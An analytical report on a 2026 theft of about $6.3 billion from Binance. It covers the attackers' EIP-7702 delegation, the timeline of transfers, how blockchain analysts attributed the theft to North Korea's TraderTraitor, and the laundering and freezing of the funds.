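The attackers also left traces of their preparations on Ethereum. 채 (2026), in *바이낸스 63억 달러 해킹, 노트북이 전부 아니었다…“추가 침투 지점” 확인됐다*, reported that the earliest trace TRM found dates from the morning of 28 October, when one of the attackers' wallets received three small transfers from the mixer Tornado Cash. The attackers probably needed a little ether for transaction fees and took it from a mixer so that nobody could connect the new wallet with an older one, since such small amounts would not be worth laundering.

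The next day the attackers uploaded a malicious smart contract (a program stored on a blockchain) to Ethereum and tested it on two new wallets. They then uploaded a revised version and rehearsed with a third wallet, moving test funds out and back. The theft began about four hours after the last rehearsal. TRM concluded that the attackers had spent at least 36 hours preparing.

That figure covers only the preparation visible on the blockchain. If Binance's account is correct, the preparation took about five months. The blockchain record fits that account well. The contract was useful only to someone who could get a Binance wallet to authorise it, so the attackers must have expected to be able to do that by the time they were testing it. Binance says they had already had access to the wallet engineers' computers for more than a week by then.

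### The transfers of 29 October

The first coins to leave were 233.46 million XRP, the currency of the XRP Ledger. Five hot wallets sent them to a single address between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC. The table combines Binance's figures with reported figures from TRM, and its dollar values are approximate.

| Time (UTC) | What the attackers took |
|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | 233.46 million XRP ($296 million) |
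| From 20:10 | About 970,500 SOL, from the Solana network, and 44.2 million OP, from Optimism |
| 20:20 | 18,270 bitcoin ($1.47 billion) |
| Within the next two minutes | 612.7 million USDT and 46.4 million TRX from the Tron network ($628 million together) |
| About 20:24 | 167,464 ether and 63 kinds of token from an Ethereum wallet, including 1.615 billion USDT |
| 20:41 to 22:39 | Further withdrawals on Ethereum, at 20:41, 20:59, 21:04, 21:44 and 22:39 |
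| From about 23:05 | Coins from wallets on two more networks, Avalanche and Polygon |
| 23:56 | 2,961.9 ether, the last unauthorised transfer |

Most of the money was gone within about 20 minutes. An investigator quoted by 채 called the XRP transfers a canary in the coal mine, because they began some ten minutes before the main withdrawals elsewhere. Consistent with this, Binance says its internal alert about large transfers came after the Solana and Optimism withdrawals but before the bitcoin left. Binance therefore had a warning before it lost the most valuable coins, though perhaps only minutes before. It did not give the time of the alert or say when it suspended withdrawals, so outsiders can't judge how quickly its staff reacted.

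The attackers immediately split the bitcoin into lots of 1,000 and 100. On Ethereum, the wallet they had taken over already had authority over a separate Binance account, and they used this to withdraw another 823 million USDC. Circle froze these tokens the same day, and the times prosecutors later gave for the two transfers match the withdrawals at 20:41 and 20:59.

TRM puts the total at $6.36 billion using each coin's price when it moved, or $6.23 billion using prices at 00:30 UTC. Chainalysis, another tracing company, put it at about $5.91 billion at the time of the theft, EconoTimes reported. Rounding can't explain a gap of more than $400 million, but Chainalysis may have counted fewer transfers or priced the rarer tokens differently.

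### Why halting withdrawals did not stop the theft

Nearly four hours passed between the first unauthorised transfer and the last. Binance suspended withdrawals during that time, but the attackers no longer needed its withdrawal system to take coins from the Ethereum wallet.

The attackers used an Ethereum feature called EIP-7702, which lets an account's owner sign an authorisation that attaches a smart contract to the account. The contract can then act for the account according to its own rules, while the private key stays where it was. The feature has legitimate uses, such as combining several payments in one transaction or letting somebody else pay the fees. The attackers got Binance's signing service to authorise their contract, whose rules let a chosen operator take out ether and tokens.

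Each authorisation works only at one point in the account's running count of transactions. This count is hard to predict for a large exchange's busy wallet, so the attackers prepared 50 authorisations for consecutive points. According to 채, the security company Blockaid found that they had submitted all 50 together, to a wallet labelled "Binance 14", and that one of them matched. The attackers needed only one valid authorisation and the other 49 had no effect, so the "50 signing transactions" Binance referred to were not 50 separate thefts.

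An EIP-7702 delegation is somewhat like a power of attorney over a bank account, which stays valid until the customer revokes it, even when the bank is closed. Binance could stop processing withdrawals and shut down its hot wallet services, but the delegation remained in force on the Ethereum blockchain. When new coins arrived in the wallet, the attackers took those too.

To remove the delegation, Binance had to sign a new one from the same wallet, pointing to an address with no program behind it. This took longer because the wallet used multi-party computation. Several machines each hold a share of the private key and produce a signature together without combining the shares, so a thief who breaks into one machine gets nothing useful.

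This arrangement protects a key against theft, and Binance has maintained that no key leaked. But it could not protect the wallet against signing requests that seemed to come from Binance itself. It also meant that employees had no single key they could use to cancel the delegation in an emergency. Binance says it had to develop a special procedure, which it completed at 00:10 UTC on 30 October, almost four hours after the attackers submitted their authorisations.

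The explanation is incomplete. The signing service had signed 50 delegations for the attackers that evening, so it could technically have signed one more for Binance. The company did not say why it couldn't use the service. It may have shut the service down, or been unwilling to rely on a system that the attackers might still have controlled. Either reason would have been sound, but an exchange that had rehearsed such an emergency would presumably have been faster.

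The delay probably cost less than its length suggests. The attackers had taken the largest amounts by about 20:24, before almost any company could have responded, and the 823 million USDC they took afterward was later frozen. The last transfer, of 2,961.9 ether worth several million dollars, went through 14 minutes before Binance removed the delegation. The attackers had sent it to the network earlier, and it had been waiting for confirmation.

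### How Binance's account changed

Binance gave its first explanation a few hours after the theft, in its *Security Incident Update*, dated 02:23 on 30 October. The company said a DevOps engineer's laptop had been compromised and may have given an attacker access to a service container.

Later that day, Binance said it had found "additional points of breach" but did not say what they were. Its chief executive, Richard Teng, wrote that the attackers had used more than one engineer's permissions, that the attack had not resulted from a single click, and that the investigation had not blamed any individual, 채 reported. By 31 October, the inquiry also covered vulnerabilities in Binance's systems, although investigators had not confirmed that the attackers had used any of them, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probe Covers New Vulnerabilities in Systems and Compromised Computer* (2026). Coverage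 of the 3 November report does not say that the attackers got in through such a vulnerability, though one may have enabled the step with the AI tool.

One would expect these changes from an investigation that works backwards. Binance's first explanation, which it marked as preliminary, quite accurately described the end of the attack, which involved a DevOps engineer's credentials and a container. Investigators then found how the attackers had obtained the credentials.

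According to 채, Binance initially said that the outflow stopped when it suspended withdrawals. By 3 November, it acknowledged that some transfers had continued after the suspension, as anyone could see on the blockchain.

Teng said the attackers wiped tools and traces as they went, so Binance's investigators had to work with damaged evidence. They could still have drawn on Engineer B's memory of his interviews, and deleting files from a laptop would not necessarily remove messages on a job platform or sign-in records on a central server. But the wiping may have left gaps, which possibly explains why Binance is much more specific about the interviews than about the AI tool. Wiping traces does little to identify the attackers, since many capable hackers do it.

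Binance has also kept some technical details confidential so that other attackers can't use them. None of the outlets that covered its report mentions published malware samples or server addresses, which security companies could compare with TraderTraitor's known tools. For now, outsiders can see only that the attackers used a recruiter, interviews and a coding assignment, as in earlier North Korean attacks. Other criminals can copy that method more easily than unpublished malware.

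The blockchain confirms the transfers, the rehearsals and the delegation, but the public has only Binance's word for the job interview and the AI tool. Binance has reasons to stress the attackers' sophistication, because a sophisticated attack is less embarrassing than a careless defence, and the company now faces questions about how it protected its customers' coins. But its account also includes details it is unlikely to have invented to look good, such as an infection it caught in June without stopping the campaign, and malware that an employee downloaded to a work computer.

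Binance said on 3 November that it was engaging independent security firms to review its findings. It had announced no timetable for the review, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

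## How blockchain analysts linked the money to North Korea

Tracing companies named a culprit well before Binance could explain the break-in. TRM Labs blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, within about ten hours of the first transfer. A second tracing company, Chainalysis, and an independent investigator known as ZachXBT also blamed North Korean hackers before the FBI published its alert on 31 October. All three based their conclusions at least partly on where the coins went.

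### Who named the hackers before the FBI did

TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) attributed the theft to North Korea with "high confidence", based on blockchain records and other intelligence. High confidence normally means that analysts think their evidence is good, but they can still be wrong. The report is dated 29 October, American time. TRM must have published it after 00:30 UTC on 30 October, the time of its latest figures, and before 06:11 UTC, when Basis Desk published *TRM Labs Links $6.36B Binance Exploit to North Korea* (2026), an AI-written news summary.

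TRM Labs' guide for security agencies, *Nation states*, explains that pairing the two can reveal who is behind an address. Readers can't tell how much of TRM's confidence about the Binance theft came from each.

Chainalysis was more specific about its sources. Its post *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), published at 09:34 UTC on 30 October, attributes the theft to TraderTraitor based on "on-chain activity observed in the hours following the hack". The company's chief executive, Jonathan Levin, said only that TraderTraitor was "likely" responsible, citing links to an earlier hack, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026), which does not identify that hack.

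ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency and posts his findings on social media, found that a single address had received money from both the Binance theft and an earlier theft from the exchange Bitget. This is the most concrete of the early findings, because other people can look up an address and the payments into it.

If Levin also meant Bitget, he and ZachXBT were describing the same link, and their agreement adds little evidence. Analysts also read one another's posts during a theft this large, so the three attributions within two days may rest on fewer than three separate discoveries.

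### Grouping addresses under one controller

A thief can use thousands of addresses, so analysts try to work out which ones belong together. A well-known rule of thumb for Bitcoin is that if a single payment draws on coins at several addresses, whoever made it probably held the keys to all of them, because spending from each address requires a signature from its own key.

The rule fails for a CoinJoin, a single transaction in which many people combine their payments so that nobody can tell who paid whom. An analyst who applied the rule would wrongly treat them all as one owner. Exchanges cause a similar problem because one company holds the keys to coins that belong to many customers.

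An ordinary Ethereum payment comes from only one account, so analysts look for other signs that accounts share an owner. They check which account paid a new account's first transaction fees, whether several accounts send money to the same deposit address, and whether they act at the same times. The Binance attackers hid the source of their first fees by taking their starting funds from Tornado Cash.

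Receiving stolen coins doesn't make someone part of the theft. According to Basis Desk, TRM saw the attackers swap USDT for ether with market makers, trading firms that stand ready to buy and sell. An analyst who keeps following the USDT after a swap is tracking the market maker, while the attackers hold the ether. The attackers also deposited stablecoins in Aave, a DeFi lending service, as security for loans of ether. That ether came from other Aave users, so an analyst has to connect the loan to the deposit rather than just follow the coins.

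Grouping addresses can establish that one person or team controls them, but analysts need a fact from outside the blockchain to name that person or team. TRM Labs' *Blockchain tracing*, a handbook for investigators, uses "attribution" more narrowly, to mean assigning an address to an entity, such as an exchange. Identifying who broke into Binance takes several more steps.

ZachXBT had much better evidence in another case. TRM Labs' *ZachXBT Uncovers Crypto Theft Network Linked to US Government Seizure Funds* describes an online argument in which a user called "Lick" shared his screen to prove how rich he was. He showed a wallet holding about $2.3 million and had another $6.7 million in ether arrive while others watched. The recording linked him to specific addresses as he used them. TRM called this a high-confidence attribution, the same grade it gave its Binance finding, though nobody is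 known to have watched the Binance thieves use their wallets in this way.

### Following money across blockchains

Each blockchain records only its own transfers. When a thief moves value from Tron to Ethereum, Tron's record shows coins going into a service and Ethereum's shows different coins coming out, so an analyst has to match the two transfers.

THORChain publishes its swaps, including the address that receives the new coins, so anyone can trace money through it. Other swap services don't publish this information, so analysts can only look for a payment of about the right size a few minutes after the deposit. At a busy service, several payments may fit.

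In the Bitget theft, for example, the tracing company AMLBot followed about 4 bitcoin's worth of stolen money from Tron to Ethereum through USDT0, a version of USDT that can move between blockchains. The hacker then converted the money to bitcoin through THORChain, as Whale Alert's *AMLBot says Bitget hacker routed about 4 BTC through Wasabi CoinJoin* (2026) reported, and sent it into a CoinJoin run with Wasabi, a privacy wallet. AMLBot could check each step against public records until the CoinJoin, after which the coins could have belonged to any of the participants who took out equal amounts.

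Another tracing company, Global Ledger (2026), stops tracing money in its own research when it reaches a mixer or exchange. It says that following the money further is possible but "often carries a high risk of error". Only an exchange's own records show which customer withdrew what, and police can request those records but private investigators usually can't.

The early Binance tracing had few of these problems. The coins came directly from wallets that TRM and Chainalysis already knew. They were on ten blockchains, with most of the value on Ethereum ($3.79 billion) and Bitcoin ($1.47 billion). When the two companies named TraderTraitor, they had only hours of movements to follow. This left less room for tracing errors than there would have been a month later, but it also gave them much less behaviour to compare with earlier thefts.

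### When money from two thefts meets

Commingling is useful evidence because coins from separate thefts are unlikely to end up together by chance. The strength of that evidence depends on where the coins were combined.

If coins from both thefts reach a private address that nobody else uses, that is much stronger evidence of a link than if they reach an exchange's main wallet, which pools many customers' deposits. Whoever holds the private address's key can spend money from both thefts.

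That key holder may still be a launderer, as Michael Barnhart's warning about Chinese launderers implies. He told Greig that TraderTraitor sells what it steals for a lump sum or a percentage, and that the buyers then bear the risk of the funds being frozen. If so, finding the Binance and Bitget coins together might show that two thieves sold to the same gang. Presumably, few launderers are willing and able to handle hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes it more likely that different thieves would use the same ones.

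A thief could also fake a link. Recipients can't refuse payments on Ethereum or Bitcoin, so a thief who wanted to implicate North Korea could send some stolen coins to an address that tracing companies had already labelled North Korean. It would cost a few dollars plus the coins he sent. Analysts can guard against this by checking whether somebody later moves those coins together with others from the address. If so, at least one person with the key has treated them as one fund.

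Coins that are combined within an hour of a theft have had little opportunity to change hands, unless the thieves arranged the sale in advance. After several days and a dozen swaps, a shared launderer becomes a much better explanation for the link. ZachXBT posted his finding within two days of the Binance theft, so those coins had not been moving for long, but the Bitget coins had been available to launderers for five weeks.

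### Matching habits to earlier thefts

Analysts also compare how thieves split large sums, which services they use and in what order, how long they wait between payments, and how they respond when a token issuer freezes funds. A group that has laundered money for years has routines, and some may be unusual enough to recognise.

Any competent thief might have done much of what the Binance attackers did. They used a peel chain, in which each payment takes a small amount off a large balance and sends the rest to a new address. Criminals have done this with bitcoin for well over a decade. The attackers also exchanged $325 million in stablecoins for only $285 million in ether, according to Chainalysis. A thief from any country would rather accept that $40 million loss than hold stablecoins that an issuer is about to freeze.

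Habits can also change. The Bybit thieves turned much of their ether into bitcoin, while the Binance thieves turned most of what they converted into ether. This is weak evidence against the same group being responsible for both thefts, since the thieves started with different coins and faced different obstacles. But if analysts accept both similarities and differences as consistent with TraderTraitor, the comparison can't test whether TraderTraitor was responsible. For that, they would need to say beforehand which habits they expect.

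A further problem is that another thief could copy the Bybit laundering, which the FBI and several companies described publicly in detail. The method worked, so a thief would have good reason to copy it even without intending to frame North Korea.

The most useful habits for attribution are the ones that analysts haven't published. An odd delay in a program or a recurring mistake in how it calculates fees would be hard for another group to copy without knowing about it. TRM and Chainalysis may well have seen something like this, and they would have reason to keep it quiet so that the thieves didn't correct it.

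### The link to Bitget

Bitget lost about $387.5 million on Thursday 24 September 2026, five weeks before the Binance theft, which some coverage dates to October. Bitget's chief executive, Gracy Chen, blamed North Korean hackers almost immediately, saying that IP addresses, behavioural patterns and "on-chain signatures" linked them to the attack (Greig, 2026, *Crypto CEO accuses North Korea of stealing $387 million from Bitget platform*). Analysts also found links between the stolen coins and past thefts by the Lazarus Group.

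An IP address is the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Hackers normally hide theirs behind rented servers, so the address rarely reveals where they are, but it can match a server used in an earlier attack. Such a match would be evidence independent of the money trail, as would the hackers' behaviour inside Bitget's systems. Chen mentioned both kinds of evidence, but the coverage doesn't list the addresses or describe the behaviour. Bitget had brought in two security companies, Mandiant and SlowMist, which could judge the evidence better than outsiders can.

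Bitget, like Binance, had an interest in making its attackers look formidable. Chen said that if Bybit could survive losing $1.5 billion, Bitget could survive its own loss. Bitget's interest is a reason to want confirmation from someone else, though it doesn't make her wrong. When Greig listed TraderTraitor's suspected thefts in November, he credited the FBI with the attributions for Bybit and KelpDAO but cited only the company for Bitget.

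The two break-ins ended in a similar way but apparently began differently. Chen said the attackers exploited a system behind Bitget's wallets to make fraudulent withdrawals look legitimate, and did not steal private keys, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million*. The Binance attackers also obtained valid approvals without a key. Bitget blamed a previously unknown flaw in another company's security product, according to Delgado (2026), in *Bitget Confirms Zero-Day Behind $387.5M Crypto Theft*, whereas Binance blames a fake job interview and a tampered download. The resemblance is weak evidence of a common culprit, because large exchanges have become good at protecting keys, which gives attackers of all kinds a reason to target the systems that use them.

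Whale Alert reported that three days after the theft, about $343 million of the Bitget coins, nearly 90% of the total, had not moved. That is also odd for a group that hands its money over quickly. The thieves may have sold the coins by handing over the private keys, which would leave no trace on the blockchain. Or Barnhart's description may not fit this theft, either because TraderTraitor changed its routine or because someone else was responsible.

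ZachXBT's link between the two thefts supports attributing the Binance theft to North Korea only to the extent that the Bitget attribution is sound. If, for illustration, there is a 90% chance that the same people committed both thefts and a 90% chance that North Korea robbed Bitget, multiplying the two gives an 81% chance that the link leads from Binance to North Korea. The total probability that North Korea robbed Binance would be higher, because it could have done so even if the link were false. The Bitget attribution itself rests partly on links to earlier thefts, each of which also had to be attributed.

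After the FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, ZachXBT's link between the two thefts became a reason to blame North Korea for the Bitget theft too. This is legitimate if the FBI had other evidence against North Korea in the Binance case. If the FBI relied on the Bitget link, the reasoning would be circular, because each attribution would depend on the other.

Even without a reliable attribution for the Bitget theft, the link would be evidence of the thieves' capabilities. Binance dates its engineer's fake interviews to September, the month of the Bitget theft. If one team did both, it was preparing to rob the world's largest exchange while robbing another through an unrelated flaw. A well-funded state operation could do that, and so could a large criminal gang, though fewer of those exist.

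### Does North Korea's record make it more likely?

An analyst who knew only the size of the Binance theft would already suspect North Korea, and figures from Chainalysis seem to justify this. The company said North Korea was responsible for almost 90% of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 and for more than $13 billion since 2021, Greig reported.

Chainalysis published these figures the weekend after the Binance theft, and they almost certainly include it. The total is easy to check roughly:

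- UN investigators counted $3 billion from 2017 to 2023.
- The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counted $2.8 billion from January 2024 to September 2025.
- The US State Department added $400 million for the rest of 2025.
- The largest known thefts of 2026 before Binance came to just under $1 billion. They were $577 million from the crypto platforms Drift and KelpDAO, and $387.5 million from Bitget.

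Together these add up to about $7.2 billion, even with four extra years at the start. The organisations count slightly differently, but that can't explain a gap of nearly $6 billion. Adding the Binance theft brings the total to about $13.5 billion.

The 90% share also doesn't fit earlier figures if the Binance theft is left out. TRM attributed 76% of losses in the first four months of 2026 to North Korea, according to ChainUp's *North Korea Crypto Hack Report 2026* (2026). Nearly all of that was the $577 million from Drift and KelpDAO, so other thieves stole about $180 million in those months. If North Korea had stolen just under $1 billion by the end of October, a 90% share would mean other thieves had stolen no more than about $110 million, an amount they had already passed by the end of April.

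Chainalysis could reasonably count the Binance theft in its North Korea figures, since it thinks North Korea did it. But those figures aren't evidence that North Korea did it, because Chainalysis had already attributed the theft to North Korea when it compiled them.

Older figures avoid this problem. North Korea stole more than $2 billion in 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the $1.4 billion Bybit theft was roughly 40% of all cryptocurrency stolen that year. That implies a total of about $3.5 billion, of which North Korea took nearly 60%. This share is a less misleading starting point, but still a shaky one, because Bybit alone accounts for most of what North Korea stole. Some very large thefts had nothing to do with North Korea. American prosecutors charged two Russians over the theft from the exchange Mt. Gox, and the person who took about $610 million from Poly Network in 2021 returned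 nearly all of it.

A starting probability like this is called a prior, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for combining it with new evidence. In the following illustration, where every number except the 60% is invented, North Korea committed 60 of 100 huge thefts. In half of those 60, the stolen coins were later combined with money from an earlier theft that analysts had labelled North Korean. The same happened in 5% of the other 40, because the thieves used the same launderer.

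| | Thefts | Thefts with a link |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 60 | 30 |
| Someone else | 40 | 2 |

Of the 32 thefts with a link, North Korea committed 30, so finding a link raises the probability that North Korea was responsible from 60% to about 94%. But if shared launderers produced links in 25% of the thefts by others, 10 of those thefts would have links instead of 2, and the probability would be only 75%.

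The result is far more sensitive to that second rate than to small changes in the prior. Tracing companies are well placed to estimate the rate by taking thefts that courts have since attributed to ordinary criminals and counting how often the coins met supposedly North Korean money. There would be few such cases, and the launderers may have changed since, but even a rough figure would be more informative than "high confidence".

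The prior probability that North Korea committed a large theft is based on earlier attributions, many by the same companies. If those companies tend to blame North Korea for large thefts that nobody can explain, they overstate its share of past thefts, which makes the next such attribution look more reliable.

### Why estimates of the loss differ

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
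| Binance | $6.34 billion | Binance's own figure for its loss |
| TRM Labs | $6.36 billion | Coins at their prices when they moved |
| TRM Labs | $6.23 billion | The same coins at 00:30 UTC on 30 October |
| Chainalysis | About $6.4 billion | Unauthorised transfers on all affected blockchains |

TRM's two figures differ by $130 million, or 2%, because prices fell that evening. Around half of the stolen funds were in dollar-tracking tokens, whose price hardly moves, so the other coins must have lost about 4% of their value.

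Binance's and TRM's figures differ by only about $20 million, which is close for a theft involving dozens of tokens. Pricing the tokens at a different moment, or using another market's price for a rare token, could easily account for the difference. Binance knows from its own records which of its wallets lost money, while TRM has to rely on its wallet labels. EconoTimes describes the $6.36 billion as transfers from wallets that TRM "associated with" Binance.

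The $5.91 billion that EconoTimes reported as Chainalysis's estimate is harder to reconcile with the $6.4 billion in the company's own post. Chainalysis wrote in the post that the coins began leaving at about 20:20 UTC, but Binance dates the first withdrawals to 20:05. In those fifteen minutes the attackers took XRP worth $296 million and SOL worth roughly $95 million. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that an early count missed both, which would account for about $390 million, or most of the gap.

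These differences show that even the simplest number in the case depends on which addresses a company includes, but they don't affect the question of who stole the money.

### What outsiders can check

The FBI published hundreds of addresses, according to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* (2026), so people can find the stolen money without buying a tracing company's software. SomaXBT, an independent researcher, used public records to follow about $242 million of it out of Tron. Chainalysis then shared his work, so the company evidently thought the tracing was sound.

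Outsiders can check in the same way the meeting point that ZachXBT found. They can see whether coins from both thefts arrived there, in what amounts, and whether somebody later moved them together. They can't tell from the blockchain whether the address belongs to North Koreans. The companies record that kind of attribution as a label, and they keep most of their labels, and the reasons for them, in private databases that they sell access to.

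Labels also change. Ari Redbord of TRM told the journalism consortium ICIJ that the company's figures "may adjust as additional intelligence emerges", though he was discussing crime on Binance's own platform. Revisions are a sign that the analysts are still working, but an outsider who sees only the current label can't tell how long it has been in place.

The 51 addresses in the FBI's Bybit notice allow a better test because the FBI has publicly linked them to that theft. If coins from Binance were combined with coins from those addresses without first passing through an exchange or a mixer, the link to the Bybit thieves would not depend on a company's private label or the uncertain Bitget attribution. It would still depend on the FBI being right about Bybit, and the coins could also have come together because different thieves used the same launderer.

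Both companies sell their services to governments and exchanges. Chainalysis advertises separately to police, national security agencies and centralised exchanges, and in its post on the theft it mentions that it helped freeze coins. An early attribution in the biggest theft on record is good publicity. A mistake would damage a company's reputation, but it could go unnoticed for years.

Blockchain analysis companies also get information through their business that most academics and journalists lack. An exchange that buys their software can tell them who owns an account, and an investigator may share an address from a seized phone. Some of this information could come from the FBI, in which case the companies' agreement with the FBI would be weaker evidence than it seems.

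The tracing firms sometimes contradict the industry. When Binance cited tracing data as proof that crime on its exchange had fallen, firms that had produced the data told ICIJ that Binance had left out important categories. But no likely customer would have objected to the firms blaming North Korea for the theft, and the US government was about to blame it too.

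## How the money was laundered and how much was frozen

By the time the FBI named TraderTraitor on 31 October, companies had frozen more than 40% of the stolen money. The thieves were swapping their unfrozen stablecoins for ether, which no issuer can freeze.

### Selling the stablecoins

About half of the stolen funds were in dollar-tracking tokens, and the thieves had little time to sell them. Tether blocked the stolen USDT on Ethereum 37 minutes after it arrived, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). If those 37 minutes are counted from the large withdrawal at about 20:24 UTC, Tether blocked the tokens shortly after 21:00.

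In their hurry to swap stablecoins for ether, the thieves lost $40 million, about 12% of what they sold. Part of the loss probably comes from how DeFi exchanges set prices. Such an exchange usually trades from a pool of two coins, and the simplest pricing rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If a pool holds X dollars in USDT and Y ether, a seller who puts in x dollars of USDT receives Yx/(X + x) ether, which is only X/(X + x) of what they would get at the starting price. A seller therefore loses 12% by selling an amount equal to about 14% of the pool's USDT.

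The thieves also sold to market makers, so the formula can't give their exact loss, but it explains why launderers split large sums even when they aren't trying to hide. After a large sale, other traders bring the pool's price back into line with the wider market, usually within minutes, because they can profit from the gap. Launderers therefore get a better price by selling in small pieces and waiting between sales.

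The stolen coins were on ten blockchains, so the thieves had to move many of them between blockchains to convert them to ether. Global Ledger counted $2.01 billion of stolen money moved through bridges between blockchains in 2025, about half of everything hackers took that year and more than three times the amount moved through mixers. The Bybit money probably makes up a large part of that. Cryptocurrency thieves commonly use bridges, so using them does little to identify a thief.

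The thieves slowed down once they held ether. By 7 November they had turned about $175 million of stolen assets into roughly 2,300 bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). They had not moved their main ether holdings or the bitcoin they had taken directly from Binance.

The FBI also forecast "further laundering stages" but did not describe them. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told ABC News that he expected the thieves to break up the money and launder it through smaller exchanges, possibly over months. Almost anyone with billions in stolen cryptocurrency would do these things, so the forecasts could come true without strengthening the case against North Korea.

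### A new wallet every 25 seconds

By 2 November, the tracing company Elliptic had counted about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and about 40,000 transactions, Greig reported. Elliptic said the hackers were moving money to a new wallet every 25 seconds. That rate is consistent with the wallet count, because 12,000 wallets at 25 seconds each would take about three and a half days, the time from the evening of the theft to the morning of 2 November.

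The 25-second figure is therefore probably an average over the whole period. The thieves may have filled several hundred wallets in a burst and then paused. The transactions average one every seven or eight seconds, day and night, which would be exhausting by hand but is easy for a program.

By 20 November, Elliptic's count had risen to more than 27,000 wallets, at least 16 blockchains, about 55 services and 90,000 transactions. The thieves had added about 15,000 wallets in 18 days, or roughly one every 100 seconds, about a quarter of the earlier pace. Transactions per wallet stayed at about 3.3, which is consistent with the same program still handling the money in the same way, though the figures are too rounded to prove it.

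The thieves were at first using almost 3,500 new addresses a day, so an exchange that loaded a complete list of bad addresses on Saturday morning could be missing thousands by Sunday. The launderers need only one unlisted address to make a deposit.

If an exchange traces each deposit back, as the FBI asked, it can catch an address that nobody has listed. But it has to repeat the check later, because an analyst may take days to work out which payment came out of a swap service.

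Exchanges that trace stolen coins also have to decide what to do with deposits that are only partly stolen. A customer might deposit ten ether, one of which was stolen from Binance and passed through three other people first. The customer may have received it for selling a laptop to a stranger. Refusing the whole deposit would punish someone who probably did nothing wrong, but if the exchange ignores small amounts, launderers can mix stolen coins with others until the stolen share falls below its limit.

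### Automation and AI agents

Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, described the laundering as "on autopilot". He thought it was probably automation with human oversight, not the work of an AI agent, according to Greig. An ordinary program follows rules written in advance, such as waiting 20 seconds after coins arrive and then sending half to each of two new addresses, whereas an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal as circumstances change.

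Pierce Vaughn, an investigator at Chainalysis, described something much like the ordinary program. He said TraderTraitor's automation has "procedures already in place" that begin the next phase as soon as a wallet receives money or there is enough liquidity, meaning coins on offer to trade against. Waiting for enough liquidity avoids the kind of loss the thieves took on their first sales.

Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) likewise reported no evidence of AI agents making decisions. The blockchain can offer little evidence of this because it records transactions and nothing about the software behind them. An AI agent carrying out a fixed plan would leave the same record as a simple script, and a model could have written the script beforehand. Still, fixed rules are enough to explain what the analysts saw. A script is also cheaper than an agent and less likely to depart from the plan when moving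 $20 million.

People seem to have made some of the larger decisions. The thieves left their biggest holdings alone for more than two weeks while smaller sums kept moving, then began emptying several large ether wallets on 17 November. It seems more likely that somebody watching prices and freezes chose that date than that a timer did.

Vaughn's account also implies that somebody built the laundering system before 29 October. An experienced state group could have built it, and so could a professional launderer who keeps a system ready for any customer.

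### Chinese launderers

Michael Barnhart says Chinese launderers quickly buy the cryptocurrency TraderTraitor steals and take on the risk that it will be frozen. He says the group hands over its coins faster than North Korea's other cryptocurrency thieves do. If he is right, professional launderers would be in charge of most of this activity.

The trade he describes exists. Bloomberg's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reported a January estimate by Chainalysis that Chinese-language networks had laundered $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about a fifth of the world total, using nearly 1,800 wallets. The unfrozen part of the Binance haul, about $3.5 billion at the prices on the day, is more than a fifth of what those networks laundered in that year, so they might have trouble laundering it quickly.

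If Barnhart is right, the automation that Vaughn attributes to TraderTraitor might belong to a syndicate that has used it for other clients. In that case, a close match between how the Binance and Bybit money was laundered would identify the syndicate but not the thief. TraderTraitor could also have hired different launderers this time, so a mismatch wouldn't rule it out.

The first hour is harder to fit into his account. Issuers froze most of the stablecoins so quickly that the launderers would have had to agree to take them before the theft. Few gangs could survive losing more than $2 billion, and fewer would risk it for coins their client had not yet stolen. It seems more likely that the thieves made the first sales themselves, or paid someone to do it, and then sold the launderers whatever was left.

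American officials have not adopted Barnhart's view. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reported that the Justice Department said on 12 November that "TraderTraitor actors continue to launder such assets" through bridges, mixers and exchanges. That wording, like the FBI's, could include hired launderers. Neither Barnhart nor the department has published evidence of who holds the keys.

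### Who could freeze the coins

Token issuers can freeze their own coins and exchanges can lock deposits, but what a DeFi platform can do depends on how its developers built it. Developers can publish a smart contract without keeping any way to change or stop it, and anyone who pays the transaction fee can then use it. They can block a thief from their website, but the thief can still send instructions directly to the contract. The answer that they couldn't stop anyone was true for platforms built this way.

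Other networks that call themselves decentralised can intervene in an emergency. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, moved coins from an address linked to the attack into a protected wallet. The independent investigator SomaXBT valued the recovery at about $32 million, or 0.5% of the amount stolen. The council says that only a vote through ArbitrumDAO, the network's governing body, can release the money, so Binance does not have it yet.

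THORChain falls between the two. No single operator can refuse a swap, but enough of them acting together can halt trading. Some operators tried this in February 2025, while the Bybit money was passing through, but others reversed the halt within minutes. Operators earn fees on swaps, including swaps of stolen coins, so they have a financial reason to keep trading open. People who say a platform like this "cannot" block thieves may mean that its operators would not agree to do it.

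### Why the frozen total kept changing

Officials, companies and journalists have given totals between $2.7 billion and $3 billion. The highest official figure comes from the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026).

| Date | Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the theft | TRM Labs | About $2.7 billion | Frozen |
| 2 November | Security experts cited by Greig | About $3 billion | Frozen |
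| 3 November | Binance | About $2.85 billion | "Frozen or intercepted" |
| 12 November | Greig | $2.7 billion | Frozen by several platforms |
| 22 November | Radar Digital | $2.85 billion | Frozen or seized |
| 23 November | US Department of Justice | Over $2.9 billion | Frozen, seized or returned with US help |

The $3 billion figure is probably Binance's $2.85 billion rounded up. The $2.7 billion figure appears to be an early count that people kept using after Binance published a higher one. There is no sign that any frozen coins escaped between the two counts.

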